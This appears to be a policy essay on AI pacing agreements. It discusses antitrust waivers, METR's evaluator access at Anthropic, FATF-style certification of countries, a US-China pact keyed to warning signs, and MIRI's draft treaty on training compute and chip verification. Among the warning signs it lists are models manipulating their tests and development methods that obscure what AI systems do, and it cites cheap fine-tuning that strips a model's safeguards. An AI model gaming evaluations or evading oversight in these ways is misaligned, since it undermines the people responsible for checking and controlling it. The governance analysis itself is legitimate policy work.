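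Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver, but lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

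A law that set the same speed limit for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. Similarly, in the European Coal and Steel Community, the High Authority could set quotas in a crisis, but steel firms could not arrange their own. Amodei prefers legislation, partly because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

### Other reasons to doubt the promises

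OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised earlier promises. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. In 2025 it said it might relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but it means a promise that looks unconditional can depend on what rivals do.

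Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public, and its new shareholders may not accept a long delay. Its directors can weigh other goals against profit because it is a public benefit corporation, and it warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down and cost it revenue. Still, Holland & Knight list directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of joining a pacing agreement.

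Open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, have made none of these promises. Customers who thought American models were improving too slowly could switch to these developers' models, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether all the lost revenue would go to China.

Critics also suspect that Anthropic's safety proposals serve its own interests. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company which adopts a costly rule and then asks the government to impose it on everyone is raising its rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that such rules would crush start-ups that could not afford to comply, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* raises the same concern about open models.

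Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He says it competes to be the safest so that other companies have to follow its example, and that job candidates who turn down rivals because of their practices often prompt those rivals to change. He also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further or weaken companies' liability for harm, a position Zvi notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted protection from competition would have little reason to expose itself to stricter state laws and more lawsuits. But a rule proposed sincerely can still favour the leading company, so its details matter more than Amodei's motives.

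### What evaluators inside a company can establish

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can object to a removal in public without revealing what was removed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

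With this access, METR could check whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules and whether it has hidden an incident. METR could probably also confirm when pretraining starts and whether staff use a new model for capabilities research during the first 14 days. That would answer much of the complaint that nobody can see the delay. But somebody would still have to decide which research counts as safety work and which models advance the frontier. AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. In November OpenAI proposed a measure based on how well its models predict text.

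METR's findings could not show that a model was safe, because the science of assessing such risks is too weak. Lifland therefore expects any decision to block a model to involve contested judgements. The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier company, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Those examiners also work for the government, whereas METR has no legal power to stop a training run. Nor can it legally demand access, as the EU's AI Office can.

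Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and secrecy among states, and it has appeared even between an American company and an American nonprofit that the company chose. Zvi thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

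The choice of evaluators raises doubts about their independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative reports that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to Accenture, whose AI business is another of Anthropic's evaluators. If so, that arrangement appears to conflict with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. Having a public body choose and pay the evaluators would remove this particular doubt.

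### Why an American slowdown leaves the problem between states

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. But he puts the American lead over China at only six to twelve months. If China kept its current pace, the slowdown he thinks most valuable would use up that lead.

But China might not keep up that speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American companies. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait for new material to learn from. On this estimate, the United States could slow down for some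 months without an agreement and keep much of its lead. It would be worse off if its companies slowed their research but kept releasing models for others to copy.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. So whether American companies can solve the problem among themselves depends largely on whether safety research takes months or years, which nobody knows.

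Beijing also has little reason to rely on promises between American companies. The companies' evaluators do not report to China, and Washington could ask the same companies to speed up again. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. Even a Chinese official who believed everything Anthropic said about its own delay would need a commitment from the American government.

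## Proposed international AI bodies and what each would require

In spring 2023 OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Within a year the search for a single global body had faded because AI raised too many kinds of problems for too many kinds of actors, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Interest has since revived, and by October 2026 more than 30 political leaders had backed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

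Such an agency could certify countries' laws, judge when AI development has become dangerous enough to slow down, or inspect data centres and stop the largest training runs. Of these roles, certifying laws would require the least authority over the United States and China, and stopping training runs would require the most. Forethought's joint project would go further and build the AI itself.

### A body that certifies countries

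Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would agree on minimum safety standards, and it would check whether each country had put them into law and was enforcing them. National regulators would still oversee the companies, so no foreign inspector would need to see a company's secrets. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

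Trager (2026) revived the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December, arguing that governments could set it up within months, while a binding treaty on the pace of AI remains out of reach. The standards might require outside testing and forbid models that pose serious biological risks. They might also let AI build its own successors only under close supervision, with people able to stop it.

Both proposals borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors, mostly officials from other member countries, examine a country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and has to follow a plan to fix them. The worst go on a blacklist, which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.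 FATF tells its members to apply extra checks to any business with blacklisted countries.

The lists work mainly because banks fear them. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face billions of dollars in fines and lose the partners it needs to make payments in dollars. Many banks therefore stop dealing with blacklisted countries. FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* describes the banks as unofficial enforcers. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. It can also move quickly, as it did when it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

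Access to advanced chips could be used to enforce AI rules, much as access to dollars is used to enforce financial rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas every item on the nuclear exporters' control list has at least six manufacturers. It proposes that an international agency check each country's AI rules and that only countries that pass be allowed to import advanced chips. Unlike the IAEA, this agency would not depend on the UN Security Council to punish violations, because a veto there could not force an exporter such as the Netherlands to sell chipmaking machines.

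Trager lists what members could withhold from uncertified countries: Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. But each exporter would be tempted to keep selling while the others stopped. ASML, which makes the Dutch machines, earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept supplying an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. If an exporter would lose 3 by stopping sales and 10 by losing its certificate, it should stop as long as it sees more than a 30 per cent chance that the other members would enforce the rule against it.

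The exporters would therefore make the first large concession. They would lose sales immediately in return for safety that everyone would share, so they would probably want compensation. Countries without frontier companies would give up little by passing the required laws and would gain secure access to chips.

Certification needs little trust between governments, because laws are public. As Trager points out, nobody has to visit California to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. Other governments would find it harder to tell whether a regulator enforces the law against its own country's most valuable company. Trager proposes that cloud providers and leading developers supply data to the international body, which would help only if the data were complete. The members would not need much shared politics either, since FATF's members include China, Saudi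 Arabia and most Western democracies.

### Whether certification would bind the leading states

Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. FATF's record suggests that joining would not make them comply. In 2016 FATF criticised the United States for letting people own companies anonymously. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, calls this a broken promise and asks whether a body that usually disciplines weaker countries can take on Donald Trump.

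FATF's assessors examined the United States again in March 2026. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* describes the body as an important remaining source of outside influence on a government that is leaving many international organisations. American officials took part in FATF's meeting in June, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). The United States has stayed in a body that criticises it, but FATF has never put it on either of its lists.

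Large members can also protect friendly countries. In 2018 China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia reportedly held up a decision to put Pakistan on the grey list. The listing went ahead after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections.

Threats to withhold chips would work poorly against both leading states. The United States could retaliate because it designs most of the best AI chips and makes essential parts of ASML's machines. China already can't buy the most advanced of these machines, so the body would have little to take away. The body could offer China access to the machines as a reward for meeting the standards, but only if Washington agreed to relax its export controls.

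Market access may be a better source of pressure. PYMNTS summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to act together and allow only AI that has passed safety tests and independent audits into their markets. This would extend the EU's approach to a much larger market.

China could respond by setting up its own certification scheme. In July 2026 it announced the creation of its World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. Two organisations that each certified their own members would divide the market without necessarily making anyone safer.

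Trager's best reply to these doubts is that the body would be useful even if it could not discipline a superpower. It would stop companies from moving to countries with weak rules, and it would produce standards that a later treaty could use. That is a good reason to create it, but the United States and China would be free to ignore it when it mattered most. The 2023 version also covers only civilian AI, not military projects.

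### A pact to slow down at agreed warning signs

Wagman would have the two rivals settle in advance when to brake, instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. The governments would first agree on a list of warning signs. Besides a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, these might include:

- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests
- rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
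- unusual increases in computing power
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what an AI system is doing.

They would then agree which kinds of development to slow or pause when a sign appeared. For example, if AI began doing more than half of a company's research unaided, the company might have to stop training larger models until outside testers had approved its safeguards. The slowdown or pause has to come before the dangerous capability does, because afterwards it may be too late.

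In a May 2026 Fortune article, Wagman argued that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because banks, like AI companies, are private firms that compete across borders. But the penalties of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) work because thousands of banks apply them. In a pact between two countries, the main penalty for a violation would be that the other country resumed the AI race.

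That may be enough if cheating does not bring a decisive advantage. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone for a year gains 1, then loses 2 for each later year that its rival races in response. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.9, the cheater would lose 0.9 on average from one year of retaliation, slightly less than it gained. Two years would raise the average loss to 1.71, enough to deter it. But retaliation would come too late if a secret project could produce superintelligence within the first year.

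The pact needs almost no shared politics, because the American and Chinese governments would have to agree only on which disasters to avoid. Whichever country reached a warning sign first would have to make the concession, and that would probably be the United States. Lee argues in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that neither country wants to slow down first. By one measure, China's best model was only 2.7 per cent behind America's in March 2026.

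Lee also sees reason for hope because Beijing cares about social stability as much as about catching up, and so would have strong reasons to control an AI that could hack state institutions or spread disorder. The third version of China's AI safety framework emphasises keeping AI controllable.

A leader that brakes first may also keep its lead for longer than the size of the lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and owes 81 per cent of its initial progress to learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes twelve months to catch up, because it has less left to learn as it gets closer. ChinaTalk gives a similar estimate of how far Chinese companies would lag without American models to learn from. However, if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The United States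 could therefore brake for a few months with less risk to its lead now than after China has built many more data centres.

### Who decides that a sign has appeared

Who decides whether a model has reached a warning sign matters as much as which signs are on the list. A company knows most about its own models, but it would lose money if it admitted that one had reached a warning sign. Its government would want to protect the country's lead, and the rival government would gain from a false alarm.

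Suppose American, Chinese and neutral experts each recognise a real warning sign 80 per cent of the time, and each see one that isn't there 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend on the voting rule as follows.

| Who can trigger the brake | Real signs that trigger it | False alarms that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China together | 64% | 1% |
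| Either of them alone | 96% | 19% |
| Any two of the United States, China and a neutral panel | 90% | 3% |

Real governments would be less honest than the two described here. If both had to agree to trigger the brake, the one whose company was close to a breakthrough could refuse. If either could trigger it alone, the one that was behind could demand a pause whenever it needed time. The neutral panel gives the best balance in this example, but it could side with one government against the other, which would make the pact supranational. Each government would then need to trust the panel, even if it did not trust its rival.

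The two governments could rely less on judgement by choosing signs that instruments can measure, such as the computing power a company uses. But the most useful signs, such as how much research AI does by itself, are visible mainly inside companies. Wagman thinks evaluators like those Amodei has invited into Anthropic could help, but notes that they solve the problem inside a laboratory, not between rival states.

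One compromise would let either government trigger a short pause and have the neutral panel decide whether to extend it. A pause over a false alarm would then last only a few weeks, and neither government could block a pause over a real danger. The leading country would still have to accept that the panel might rule against it.

### An agreement to stop large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people continued to use existing models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

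The strictest rules depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets an upper limit on the computation used to train an AI model. The limit is a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them limit training, and the highest limit is a thousand times greater than MIRI's, which is the lowest. Scher and colleagues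 chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The treaty body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the upper limit. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. The treaty body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and could limit annual production. Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy new chips.

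The treaty also restricts research, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run too small to need approval could match one at today's upper limit. The treaty body would therefore ban or monitor work on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

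An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Both would have to agree to every decision, and either could veto the technical staff's proposals. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the Council's approval. The Council could also amend the treaty for all members, including those without a seat. The body would therefore be almost entirely intergovernmental for the two countries but supranational for the other members, like the UN Security Council.

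If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make a country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence, including sabotaging its computers or bombing its data centre. The member would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large groups of chips, and it would still risk attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

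The United States and China would make their main concessions at the same time, which the Baruch Plan did not provide for. The United States would give up the benefit of its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and China would give up the chance to overtake it. Other countries would have to obey rules made by these two governments in return for safety and access to chips. They might accept this during a crisis, but resentment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests they would want more say later.

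Scher and colleagues designed the treaty for parties that do not trust each other, but the clause on Protective Actions requires a good deal of trust. Two nuclear powers would each have to believe the other would not use it as an excuse for an ordinary attack. Scher and colleagues respond that the clause only makes explicit what states would do anyway, and they limit it to stopping superintelligence. But a government under attack could not be sure its rival would respect that limit.

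Neither government is close to accepting such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building steps, then adding restrictions as leaders become more worried.

### What inspectors could verify

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching the data centres that countries declare, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible with enough cooperation. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips in a declared data centre are doing, they can insist that they be switched off. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them.

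Engineers are also finding ways to check declared data centres without seeing everything in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the inspecting side records a digital fingerprint of all the data going in and out. It can later ask the operator to show that the work it declared matches those fingerprints. This resembles the sensor that American inspectors used at Votkinsk. But the method would not detect chips outside the data centre where inspectors install it.

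Hidden chips are the weakest point. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, but smaller ones are much harder to find. A determined government might be able to hide a data centre with several times 10,000 H100s.

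This is a serious problem for MIRI's treaty. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in little more than a day. They reply that the limit is well below the level they consider dangerous, and that tracking new chips would stop a hidden stock from growing. The treaty would also offer asylum to people who reported violations. These measures would make a large secret programme very risky but could not rule out a small one.

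The restrictions on research would be even harder to verify, because a few people can develop a new method on ordinary computers. Monitoring researchers could also help a repressive government, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification methods could serve harmful ends. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think a company or government in control of superintelligence would threaten freedom far more.

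A limit on training would do little about the misuse of models that already exist. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with less than a dollar's worth of extra training. Gomes proposes an institution with functions like the IAEA's that would make open models safer through controls in the chips instead of simply restricting access to the models.

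### Why a pause becomes harder to maintain

A pause that works at first may not last. In Gan's model, companies keep adding chips during a pause, so each month a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier faster. Its rival has less time to respond, so it needs closer and more expensive monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile once the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

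With computing power doubling every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than 6 over two years. Gan finds that the agreement can last 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth starting.

These results depend on assumed values for what each country gains, so the exact months mean little. But they show why a five-year pause, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposed for 2035 to 2040, would probably need limits on new chips as well as on training. MIRI's treaty allows for such limits and bans research into better chips, which would slow Gan's clock but also make the treaty more expensive for chipmakers and everyone who wants to use more of today's AI.

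### A suspicion of hidden training

Suppose American officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that China is keeping its promises. They then receive intelligence suggesting that a Chinese company is secretly training a dangerous model at an undeclared site. (China could equally suspect an American company.) They would receive this kind of intelligence 70 per cent of the time if China were cheating and 20 per cent of the time if it were not.

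The United States should now put the chance that China is complying at only 53 per cent. In the first assurance game, restraint is the better choice only when that chance is above 67 per cent, so the United States would start racing even though China is more likely than not to be complying. If inspectors who had a 90 per cent chance of detecting any violation then searched the site and found nothing, the estimate would rise to 92 per cent. A compliant China would therefore have a strong reason to let them in, unless they might also discover something else it needed to keep secret.

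**Under certification,** the international body would probably learn of the undeclared site only if the United States shared its intelligence, because the site would not appear in cloud providers' data. The body could ask China's regulator to investigate, and the body's members could withdraw China's certificate if the answer was unsatisfactory. Governments and companies elsewhere would then stop selling to China. The process could take many months, and by then the company might have finished training the model.

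Under Wagman's pact, intelligence agencies or evaluators might notice a Chinese company using computing power in an unusual way. If both governments had to agree that this was a warning sign, China could deny it. If either could decide alone, the United States could demand a pause, but if the company refused, it could only end its own restraint and impose any agreed penalties. A neutral panel could reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm, but only if China gave it enough information.

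**Under MIRI's treaty,** the United States would report its concern to China, the Council and the head of the technical staff. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The United States could then ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council approved, China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so China could block an inspection of its own site.

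The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, has a better rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, neither China nor the United States could alone block an inspection requested by the other. However, no government asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to inspect does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

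If China refused, the United States could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the site. MIRI's treaty could therefore produce the fastest answer when the suspected state cooperates, but it could also lead to the most dangerous confrontation if that state refuses. Changing the voting rule would reduce that danger, but each superpower would have to accept inspections it had voted against.

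### What each design requires

| | Certification of countries | Pact on warning signs | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers | Sets standards and assesses countries' laws | Decides when to slow development | Inspects data centres, tracks chips and prohibits training |
| Authority over the United States and China | Commercial pressure, which they could resist | None if each has a veto, but real if a neutral panel can outvote them | Very little, because each has a veto |
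| Trust | That national regulators enforce their laws | That whoever judges the signs is impartial | That inspectors do not spy and that nobody misuses the right to attack |
| Shared politics | Agreement on minimum standards | Agreement on which disasters to prevent | The same, plus other countries' acceptance of rule by two |
| First concession | Exporters of chips and machines lose sales | The country that reaches a warning sign first slows down | Both leading states stop large training runs and open their data centres |
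| Verification | Public laws, assessments and companies' data | Evidence from inside companies and from intelligence | Continuous inspection, chip tracking and a search for hidden sites |
| Most likely failure | The leading states ignore it | They disagree about whether a sign has appeared | Hidden chips, or a refused inspection that leads to an attack |
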